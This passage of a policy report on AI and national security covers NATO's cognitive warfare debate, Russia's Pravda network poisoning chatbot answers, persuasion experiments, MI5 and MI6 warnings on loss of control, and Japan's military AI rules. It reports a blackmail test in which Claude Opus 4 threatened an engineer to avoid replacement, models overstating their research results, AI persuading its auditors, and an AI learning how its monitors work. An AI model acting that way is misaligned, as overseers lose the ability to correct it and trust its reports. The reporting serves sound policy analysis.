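| Warfighting Capstone Concept | 2021 | Long-term military concept, with "cognitive superiority" among its five priorities |
| Revised AI strategy | 2024 | Agreed policy; covers AI-enabled information operations |
| Cognitive Warfare Concept | 2025 | Approved military concept of the two strategic commands |
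| Chief Scientist's report | 2025 | Research; carries a notice that it is not NATO's official position |

The AI strategy is the clearest example of a policy that every government accepted, and its language is fairly restrained. The most dramatic warnings come from individuals. Krewson, for example, wrote in an article marked as the author's views that people may wake up to find "our thoughts are no longer our own".

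The Chief Scientist's report treats AI as one of several technologies that increase the reach of manipulation, along with biotechnology and advances in neurobiology. It does not mention AGI, loss of control or catastrophic risk.

### Where AI comes in

The most obvious use of AI is to produce large amounts of text, pictures and video in many languages. National intelligence services have already reported AI-generated fake news and AI-translated propaganda.

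AI can also tailor material to its readers. Krewson describes GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to state security agencies, whose leaked documents The New York Times reported on in 2025. Its software searches social media profiles and generates propaganda to suit them. The company claims that it can track more than 180,000 Hong Kong accounts on X and that it has profiled over 2,000 American political figures. During Taiwan's 2024 elections, the system recommended narratives meant to weaken the governing party. Krewson concedes that not all of these operations proved decisive.

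*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on how much tailoring helps. One team found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects from personalisation. Krewson describes a possible future in which an adversary goes further, using heart rate and sleep data from a smartwatch to send its message when the wearer is tired or upset. She gives no example of anyone doing this.

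AI can also run false accounts that hold conversations with strangers. Covert influence operations reportedly already use it this way, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

Finally, an adversary can try to influence the systems that choose what people see. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence that predicts influence will shift from creating content towards manipulating how platforms select and filter it. Russia's Pravda network is the best-documented attempt to manipulate chatbots in this way.

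### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, run from Moscow, that very few people read. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that its operators almost certainly intend it to shape the answers of AI chatbots. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", after large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It works roughly like this:

1. The sites copy articles from Russian state media and pro-government bloggers and republish them in many languages.
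2. Automated programs that collect web pages pick up the copies.
3. The copies reach a chatbot either because its developer trained it on those pages or because it searches the web when someone asks a question.
4. The chatbot repeats a false claim, and the user sees it as an answer from a familiar product.

The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day, according to figures from the monitoring company NewsGuard cited in Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*. Riddle estimates about three million a year and reports that the network's sites get almost no genuine traffic. The Decoder reports that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

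In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them more than 33% of the time. A year later, DFRLab found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. In July 2026, researchers were still finding chatbots that cited Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

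This evidence shows that the material gets into chatbots' answers, but gives little indication of how many people see it. NewsGuard asked about stories it already knew the network had spread, so its 33% is not the share of ordinary answers that contain Russian propaganda. A chatbot may also repeat an obscure claim because no reliable outlet has written about it, in which case even a small website could have the same effect. UTS (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, asked whether the alarm had become a moral panic after similar warnings about elections in Australia and Japan. Settling that would require counting how often real users ask questions that lead to these articles.

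### AI against professional persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, measured how talking with a persuasive AI system affects people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Participants talked to an AI model or to a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far human persuaders moved opinion compared with that group, and how much further AI moved it.

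| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and were paid to research them, and the best could win £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

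The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When limited to the debaters' length and pace, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing which persuaders made things up. A propagandist could therefore let a model invent facts with little loss of persuasiveness.

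The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these gains faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

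### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot to test persuasion in something closer to normal use, where people are not paid to discuss politics with a chatbot for 15 minutes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, let them get used to the chatbot for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

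For the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert version would have shifted 1% of voters and the open version 21%. The estimate of the covert effect is too uncertain to rule out no shift.

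The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. Its arguments were also weak, since a typical covert mention ran to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments as others but were no more persuaded. Compared with the second group, they also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

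Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they paid people to use the chatbot often, so a real campaign might do worse. But it might do better if a company retrained its model to persuade, which the researchers did not try.

The tenfold gap partly reflects timing, because researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. If that effect faded to about a seventh of its initial size, as AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would be roughly 0.05, not far above the covert effect. This comparison is rough because the two teams studied different issues in different countries, and nobody has measured how quickly the covert effect fades.

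### What the experiments imply for NATO

Velez and colleagues controlled their chatbot's instructions. The Pravda network's operators rely on chatbots picking up their articles, so they probably have even less effect on most users' opinions. A hostile state could use false accounts to start conversations, where AI is strongest, but it would need strangers to keep replying. Getting people's attention is the main obstacle to mass persuasion, and better models do not remove it.

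The danger may be greater for a few targeted individuals. A fake account could talk to a soldier or an official every day for months, and neither team tested repeated, openly persuasive conversations.

The experiments also leave out much of what NATO fears, because an adversary may only want to create doubt. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018, Russia offered dozens of incompatible explanations. Krewson and Clarke argue that the goal was to make the truth seem unknowable. Krewson similarly believes that Russian stories about the 2013 chemical attack in Ghouta, Syria, helped to delay and then prevent American strikes. But she also mentions the mistrust left by false claims about Iraqi weapons, and does not show how much each factor mattered. NATO could test this in its exercises by giving some headquarters staff contradictory reports and measuring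 whether they take longer to decide.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with aims of its own could use persuasion on the people who audit it. NATO's texts on cognitive warfare deal with adversaries, so they do not cover this danger, which has no hostile state behind it.

### The dispute over the concept

Critics' first complaint is that the concept is vague, and its history partly supports them. 360isr's *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do* points out that Allied Command Transformation earlier defined cognitive warfare as "activities". Krewson and Clarke now insist that it is the fight itself, not something a state does. Yet the Chief Scientist's foreword calls for the ability to "conduct Cognitive Warfare", while the body of the same report describes the underlying research as purely defensive. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* argues that this ambiguity also hinders coherent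 political and legal responses.

*Cognitive warfare* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Security, rejects the word "warfare". It argues that war requires both sides to use violence or be ready to, and that NATO may misjudge its priorities if it believes digital campaigns can win wars. It also objects that NATO treats the brain as weapon, target and battlefield at once. It proposes using the older term "subversion" and naming the emotion involved. For example, a fake video of a collapsing bank would be "fear-based subversion", and officials would know to watch for panic and queues at cash machines.

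Defenders of the concept reply that the older terms miss something. Girodano (2026), who worked on NATO's early studies, maintains in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* that the subject is more than "PSYOPS with better tools". Krewson and Clarke respond to the comparison with hybrid warfare, which describes how a state combines cyberattacks, proxies and economic pressure. In their view, cognitive warfare describes the target, since an attack on an energy network might really be aimed at people's confidence in their government. The distinction is useful, though "subversion" could express it too.

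The complaint about exaggeration is harder to answer. Krewson writes that logic drives only 2–15% of human thinking and that emotion, instinct and unconscious processes drive the other 85–90%. She acknowledges that these figures are debated, and the two ranges are not quite consistent. Vandier cites an estimate that Russia spends up to $2 billion a year on cognitive warfare, but this shows only how hard Russia is trying, not whether it is succeeding. Krewson and Clarke concede that the evidence for mass persuasion is "modest". They want NATO to focus instead on making its adversaries' work harder and more expensive. This goal is sensible but much less ambitious than Vandier's language suggests.

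The most serious objection to the concept is that it could militarise public debate. Vandier wrote that "every public debate" had become a potential battleground. A citizen who sincerely opposes sending troops abroad may make the same argument as a Russian influence account. Officers who think of that argument as an attack may start to see the citizen as part of the attack.

Krewson and Clarke propose that civilian institutions in each country protect the public at home, because they believe armed forces that police what their own people think have already given up democratic values. NATO's military staff would act only abroad, mainly by openly publishing true information, and would use deception only against military opponents. The staff could act within limits that governments set beforehand, without asking the North Atlantic Council each time, as NATO pilots already do when they intercept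 aircraft over the Baltic.

This would answer much of the objection if NATO adopted it, but it is still only a proposal. Borders are also harder to police online than in the air, because a message meant for Russian readers can reach Russian speakers in Latvia within minutes. If military staff had standing permission to act, they would have to decide for themselves what counts as part of the cognitive fight, using a definition that depends on an adversary's intentions.

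## British intelligence chiefs: AI that may escape human control

Britain's intelligence chiefs have warned that an AI system could escape human control with no hostile state behind it, a danger that the Norwegian and Estonian threat assessments leave out. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described it as something his service should study for the future. By December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, was calling the technology that could cause it "imminent". The public evidence supports their case for preparing much more strongly than it supports the claim that the technology is imminent.

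### From a future risk to an imminent one

McCallum's annual speech of 16 October 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, was mostly about terrorism and hostile states. In a short passage on AI, he said MI5 also had to think about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario and was optimistic about technology on the whole. He argued that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could do.

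That argument departs from the usual idea of a threat. Norway's PST, for example, defines a threat as requiring an actor with an intention that could lead to harm. McCallum wanted his service to study a danger that might have no intention behind it. He did not explain how a system would escape human control.

Metreweli gave her first public speech as head of MI6 two months later (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*). She focused more on who holds advanced technology than on what it might do by itself. She argued that control over it was passing from states to companies and sometimes to individuals. She also wanted her officers to be as fluent in the programming language Python as in foreign languages.

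Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, spoke about hacking at a London conference in October 2025. She advised companies to keep their crisis plans on paper, because some attacks would get through. GCHQ's most detailed public judgements on AI come from the NCSC and are also mainly about hacking.

AI had become a main subject by McCallum's next annual speech, on 13 October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) put it in the headline beside two hostile states. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes McCallum as saying that history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". In 2025 he had spoken of AI systems, whereas "actor" is the word intelligence services use for states, terrorist groups and spies. He did not use the terms AGI or superintelligence in that remark, though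 an actor able to out-think people would fit either term.

Most of McCallum's other examples were about people misusing AI. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He also said AI was "supercharging" the contest between hackers and defenders and could produce propaganda tailored to each reader. He was most worried about AI being misused for biological weapons, although he said nobody had yet realised that potential.

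Metreweli returned to the subject on 5 December 2026 at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. In the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she describes conflict, technology and the loss of trust as three connected forces. Sabotage and other hostile acts short of war have no agreed rules, so governments can easily misread each other. She warned that increasingly autonomous tools, "trained in this time of tension", could add "unprecedented danger".

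Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that the "potentially catastrophic risks" she described were forms of misuse. Rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography on which the world economy depends. She discussed loss of control separately, saying that with "imminent recursive self-improvement", people needed mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities from growing beyond their ability to oversee or control them. Gulf News combined the two in its headline, so a reader could easily think that MI6 had called loss of control a catastrophic risk.

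In 2025, McCallum had only mentioned loss of control. Metreweli came closer to assessing it by describing a way it could happen, but she gave no reasons for thinking that self-improvement was near. The word "imminent" is also not on the British probability yardstick.

She was more specific about what she wanted. According to Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to do three things:

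- let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release
- give defenders priority when a model has serious offensive capabilities
- keep a human at the decision point as systems become more autonomous

Open-weight models have to be tested before release, which Metreweli called "a one-way door". If researchers find a dangerous capability afterwards, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

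She also proposed crisis hotlines with China, along with shared incident reporting and testing. The hotlines would address her worry about governments misreading each other. If an AI agent made by a Chinese company broke into a British power company's network while trying to complete an ordinary task, British officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. Over a hotline, Chinese officials could say that it was an accident and help shut the agent down. British officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, which would be easier if the two countries had already been reporting smaller incidents to each other.

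### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which is part of MI5, in his 2026 speech, the day after the Cabinet Office published a wider set of measures against AI risks. Constantin reports that the centre draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities" and to give government "a single version of the truth", so that departments do not offer ministers competing views.

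Departments could easily disagree about AI because each sees a different part of the problem. Suppose ministers want to know whether a new model will help terrorists make a biological weapon. The AI Security Institute can test how well the model answers questions about viruses. MI5 may know whether any terrorists are asking such questions, and the National Crime Agency may know whether criminals are selling a version without safeguards. If each reported separately, ministers might hear that the model answered alarmingly well, that no terrorist seemed interested and that the safeguards no longer mattered. Even if all three reports were accurate, ministers would still not know how large the danger was.

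MI5 already has two centres that combine evidence in this way. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, set up in 2003, brings together analysts from the intelligence services, the police and government departments. It sets the national terrorism threat level on a five-step scale from "low" to "critical", which gives police forces and stadium owners a common basis for deciding how much security they need. The other centre assesses threats from hostile states.

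This model suits misuse of AI better than loss of control. Terrorism analysts can compare new intelligence with decades of attacks and foiled plots. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that evade their owners, so AITAC would have to rely more on laboratory tests and small incidents. MI5's officers are also used to investigating people, which may lead the centre to focus more on terrorists who use AI than on AI that acts on its own. The law does not require that focus, since the Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5 the broad task of protecting national security, including against espionage, terrorism and sabotage.

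A single version of the truth can also be wrong, as it was in 2002, when British intelligence bodies jointly assessed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Nobody found the stockpiles after the invasion. Ministers had heard one clear view, and it might have served them better to hear how thin the evidence was. AITAC could reduce this danger by stating its confidence in each judgement, as British standards already require. It would also help to let AI Security Institute staff record a dissent when they think MI5 has misread a test.

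The centre's knowledge of the most advanced models depends on companies' cooperation. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and they write that its early access has been under threat. If a developer refused, AITAC would have to assess that model from public information and its intelligence sources.

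### The argument behind the warnings

Neither chief set out the whole case in one place, but their speeches fit together into an argument of three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable very quickly.
2. The people and institutions that oversee them are not keeping up.
3. A system more capable than its overseers could out-think them.
4. Security services should therefore prepare before such a system exists.

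There is good evidence that AI capability is rising fast. Metreweli spoke of "unprecedented leaps", and the Zero Energy hacking results, which British officials had published four days earlier, are a good example. Hacking is only one skill, though, and progress in other fields could be slower.

The claim about oversight is also fairly well supported. Britain's main testing body works by invitation, and Metreweli herself expects regulation to lag behind the technology. She praised the prime minister and King Charles, who had that week presented voluntary principles for developers, for recognising this. Developers have admitted to gaps of their own. Lin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Lin also reports that in October 2026 Anthropic let six researchers from METR, a non-profit that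 evaluates AI models, see roughly as much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, though the company can exclude some details, such as customer data.

Evidence is hardest to find on whether an AI system could out-think the people in charge of it, since, as McCallum said, there is no precedent. Lin describes a 2025 experiment much like the blackmail test that the House of Lords Library recounted. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 read in a fictional company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it usually threatened to reveal the affair unless he left it in place. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was a last resort, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in normal use. It does show that a model can act against the people responsible for it, but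 the threat was crude and easy to detect, so it fell short of out-thinking them.

A system might not need to be cleverer than its overseers, however. In the 1940s Kim Philby ran the MI6 section that worked against Soviet intelligence while he was a Soviet agent. He was no more intelligent than many of his colleagues, but he knew what they looked for and they trusted him. An AI system that had learned how its monitors worked could have the same advantage, particularly if staff relied on it.

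Intelligence also gives a system little power without access. A highly intelligent model on an isolated computer, with no money, network connection or control over machinery, can do harm only by persuading someone. McCallum's image of a smarter actor is weak here, because states and terrorists have their own resources, while people decide what an AI system can reach. Limiting that access is a practical step governments can take well before anyone knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

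A small assessment centre costs little, so a modest chance of serious harm is enough to justify it, even if some premises of the argument are uncertain. AITAC's analysts would need time to learn the subject, and waiting for proof could mean starting too late. More drastic measures, such as stopping the development of new models, would need much better evidence.

### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

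McCallum was concerned that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could gain new capabilities if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). A terrorist with no scientific training would be one example.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something close to this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could be due to chance.

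The result is less reassuring than it looks. So few participants completed the whole set of tasks that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit from AI. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.7 times, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.6 times. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since.

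Experts the Guardian consulted after McCallum's speech emphasised a different danger. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said the more immediate concern was states and well-resourced groups, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She said weapon-makers need more than information, and that practical know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers. The trial is consistent with her view of these barriers, since its participants had a working laboratory and most still failed. It did not test her main claim, that AI amplifies existing expertise, because none of the participants were experts.

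Some people appear to be trying. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This suggests that the users expected a refusal, but a legitimate researcher in a country Anthropic does not serve might do the same. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points to scientists who recently used AI to produce new viruses. They were experts, as Lentzos would predict. Guerra argues for several layers of defence before anyone turns such methods into a weapon.

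McCallum was therefore right to describe the danger as potential. The best available trial gives little support to his worry about unskilled attackers, at least with the models of 2025. He would have better grounds to worry about a trained microbiologist who joined a terrorist group, or about a state laboratory. MI5 would also have a reasonable chance of noticing them, because they need equipment and suppliers.

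### Is self-improvement imminent?

Metreweli's warning about control depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The danger comes from how fast this could become. If the first model took 12 months to develop and each model halved the time needed for the next, the fourth generation would take only six weeks. If each model instead cut the time by a tenth, the fourth would take nearly nine months. The AI Security Institute needed five months to build Zero Energy, so its staff could probably keep up at the slower pace, but with only six weeks between models they could not design one new test before the next model appeared.

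Whether self-improvement is "imminent" depends on what counts as self-improvement. If it only means that AI helps people build better AI, it has already begun, because engineers at AI companies use AI to write code. The danger to oversight is much greater if AI can also choose research questions, invent methods and judge the results while people only watch.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that examined the claims about Mythos, published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether AI models can invent methods. Epoch asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

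Both also overstated their results when they wrote them up, which may matter as much for oversight as the low scores. If a company let AI run its research, its managers would learn about new models largely through such reports. The managers could then believe a safety method worked when it did not, even if no system was trying to escape.

The test may understate or overstate what the models can do. Epoch AI gave them a single problem, and a different one might have suited them better. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve it. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. Such tests get harder to run as models learn about more recent research.

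Metreweli may know more than Epoch AI. She said MI6 was "with the labs", and companies often have stronger models than those they sell. MI6 might have seen one of these do original research, but she gave no sign of it in Doha. Outsiders can only judge the public evidence, which suggests that AI was speeding up parts of AI research but could not yet replace the people who invent new methods. "Plausible within a few years" would have been easier to defend than "imminent".

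### What the critics say

Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, complains that McCallum's 2026 speech read like a spy film script. The charge is awkward for McCallum, who had distanced himself from film plots a year earlier. His talk of AI-enabled drones and bioweapons does sound like a film, and he offered few details that listeners could check. He did say that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI, which is a claim about its own cases. Much of the speech also covered familiar dangers. He called Russia "aggressor number one" and said that MI5 was spending more on countering hostile states than it had during the Cold War.

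The best reason to question MI5's new duty is that its older ones need the same staff. MI5's caseload on hostile states has quadrupled in ten years, according to McCallum, and its terrorism work is now about as large. Analysts who move to AITAC are not available to investigate suspected saboteurs. MI5 could reply that the centre borrows staff from other bodies and that AI is part of many of the older threats.

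In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, supports the new centre and agrees that AI lowers the barriers for extremists. Her example is a video by supporters of the Islamic State group, in which an AI-generated newsreader presented a broadcast after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert hall. But she argues that McCallum made only passing references to the algorithms that choose what people see online, and understated their role in radicalising teenagers. MI5 was investigating a child of 13 at the time. AITAC could study these algorithms too, since they are AI systems that may have effects their owners don't intend.

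Another objection is that intelligence chiefs benefit from alarming the public, because frightened ministers are more likely to give them money and powers. This is a good reason not to accept "imminent" on Metreweli's word alone, but it does not explain everything the chiefs asked for. Independent testing before release would mostly give work to civilian evaluators, and crisis hotlines would mean closer contact with a country that MI5 accuses of spying on Britain.

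Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, would go much further than either chief and ban superintelligent AI. In a commentary for RUSI, Browne (2026) argues that humanity has so far been lucky with nuclear weapons but cannot expect to be lucky with AI beyond its control. If Metreweli is right that self-improvement is imminent and that a released model cannot be recalled, her requests to developers look weak, because companies can decline them. A ban would bind companies, but only if the United States and China accepted it and could verify each other's compliance. Metreweli's hotlines and incident reports require far less agreement, and the two countries would need something like them to make a ban work.

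## Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada

Japan and South Korea want military AI partly because they have fewer young people to recruit. NATO and the British defence ministry give this reason much less weight. Japan and South Korea are also close to China and North Korea and depend on American forces for their defence. Australia and Canada feel these pressures less directly. All four governments plan to use more AI while keeping people responsible for it. When their defence ministries write about control, they mostly mean a commander's control over weapons, not the wider risk of losing control of AI that Britain's intelligence chiefs have raised.

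### Japan's cautious start

In July 2024, Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first AI policy, *防衛省AI活用推進基本方針* (Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI, 2024). The minister announced it alongside the ministry's first strategy for cyber personnel, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (2024).

Japan's defence ministry gave two reasons for using AI: warfare was changing, and the country's population was ageing and shrinking, so the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's armed forces) had to use their people more efficiently. It compared Japan with the United States, which was considering AI for its command systems, and with China, which was reportedly building AI-equipped drones. The ministry wrote that it could either become an efficient organisation that shapes its own future or fall behind and stay inefficient and old-fashioned.

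For all this urgency, it took a modest view of the technology. It described AI as software that finds patterns in data and applies them to a problem someone has set. AI could not take in everything happening around a person and work out what the problem was, and it gave limited answers in situations without precedent. The ministry therefore thought AI suited tasks that meet four conditions:

- People have already identified the problem.
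- A correct answer exists, or at least something that looks like one.
- An AI function, such as sorting images or detecting anomalies, can solve the problem.
- There is enough good data for training.

Predicting which spare parts a destroyer will need next month meets all four conditions, but judging whether a Chinese exercise near Taiwan is cover for an invasion does not, because the People's Republic has never invaded Taiwan and there are no past cases to learn from.

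The ministry chose seven areas to concentrate on: identifying targets, analysing intelligence, command and control, logistics, unmanned vehicles, cyber security and office work. In command and control, software would suggest courses of action and a commander would choose among them. The ministry also hoped AI could help with jobs that depend on the skill of long-serving specialists.

It acknowledged that it had not been properly organised to use data, that some of its work still ran on paper, and that each service had built its own information systems. It had only begun to build a common data system for AI in fiscal 2023. These weaknesses matter because an AI system becomes less accurate when the data it processes in use differ from its training data. For example, software that learned to recognise ships from photographs of merchant vessels in Tokyo Bay might misidentify fishing boats near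 a remote island.

The ministry listed errors, bias and misuse as risks. It borrowed its principles from non-binding guidelines that two civilian ministries had written mainly for companies. One principle is that people should be able to control a system, with monitoring where necessary. The ministry did not mention AGI in its chapters on uses and risks. Its description of AI also largely excludes AGI, because the four conditions depend on AI being unable to identify problems for itself.

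### How Japan reviews AI weapons

The ministry turned its principles into a procedure in June 2025. In Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), the minister again cited new ways of warfare and the "rapidly declining population". The procedure itself is in Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025). It covers equipment from the first concept to the end of development:

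1. Officials ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive power. If it does not, the project is low-risk, and the office running it checks its own work.
2. If it does, a panel that includes legal experts reviews the concept before the project starts. Forces must be able to use the equipment lawfully, and it must not be a lethal weapon that works "completely without human involvement". The ministry cancels a project that fails.
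3. A project that passes counts as high-risk. Ministry staff who know AI then review the technology at four points: before the project starts, before they approve the design, before testing and before the equipment enters service.

The technical review has seven requirements. The design must make human responsibility clear, help operators understand the system, limit unfair bias, allow later checks, work reliably, fail safely and comply with the law.

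Software that predicts when an engine needs repair would be low-risk. A drone that searches for enemy landing craft and attacks them would go to the legal panel. The panel would ask whether the drone can distinguish a landing craft from a fishing boat, and whether someone in the chain of command exercises judgement over its use. If the project went ahead, the technical reviewers would ask whether the operator could intervene in time, and what would stop a tired operator from accepting every target the drone proposed.

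This test is easy to apply, but it is based only on the danger from weapons. Britain's directive on military AI can require approval from senior officials even for a system that doesn't fire weapons. In Japan, an AI agent that managed a military network would probably count as low-risk, although it could cut off a headquarters by mistake or leak secrets. The guideline also covers only research and development, so it would not apply to a frontier model that the ministry bought ready-made for its staff.

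The Japan Times raised two other problems. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity hard to ensure, and the reviewers depend on how much companies disclose about data they regard as intellectual property. The ministry can ask outside experts about technical matters, but only "as necessary". NATO's own bodies have the same weakness, but Japan's procedure is stricter in one respect because it states when officials must cancel a project.

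All 14 tools that the ministry's appendix suggests for the technical review come from a toolkit published by the US Defense Department. One is a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system. Another detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data, the problem the ministry had described in 2024. Most of the tools are open-source, so Japan could keep using them if the US stopped supporting them.

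### Japan's white paper of 2026

Japan's Ministry of Defense released its annual white paper on 4 August 2026. *Defense of Japan 2026* (2026), a digest of the paper, calls China "the greatest strategic challenge" and North Korea a more "grave and imminent threat" than ever before. Japanese fighters took off to meet foreign aircraft 595 times in the year to March 2026, including 366 times in response to Chinese aircraft and 214 times in response to Russian ones. In December 2025, a Chinese fighter intermittently aimed its radar at a Japanese military aircraft for about 30 minutes.

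AI appears mainly in a chapter on new ways of warfare. The ministry observed that AI and networks had sped up battlefield decisions in Ukraine, and that AI-generated videos and images had become a more serious threat in information warfare. The chapter does not mention AGI or AI that acts against its users. Like the northern European services, the ministry saw AI as making known adversaries more dangerous, but unlike them it also had a large weapons programme to build in response.

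That programme is called SHIELD, a coastal defence made up of ten types of cheap drones that fly, sail or travel underwater. The ministry wants it in place in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. In a planning paper, *防衛力の変革の方向性②* (2026), the ministry set aside 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems in fiscal 2026 and called them urgent because Japan must be able to defend itself even as its population falls.

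However, a force with thousands of drones still needs technicians to repair them, specialists to update their software and operators to supervise them. *Assessing Japan's 2026 Defence White Paper*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, found a tension between automation and staffing in the white paper. Japan may need fewer soldiers on its beaches but then have to compete with technology companies for engineers. Robson and Kusumoto (2026) reported in the US military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the ministry plans to work more closely with those companies and with start-ups.

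In September 2026 Japan's defence ministry published a study of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, in which American forces had used AI to select targets and means of attack. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), the ministry concluded that Japanese forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making. NATO and British officials usually argue that they must be faster than their adversaries, but Japan's ministry also worried about being too slow for its allies. If an American headquarters chose a target in two minutes and the Japanese one needed twenty to agree, the two forces could not really fight together.

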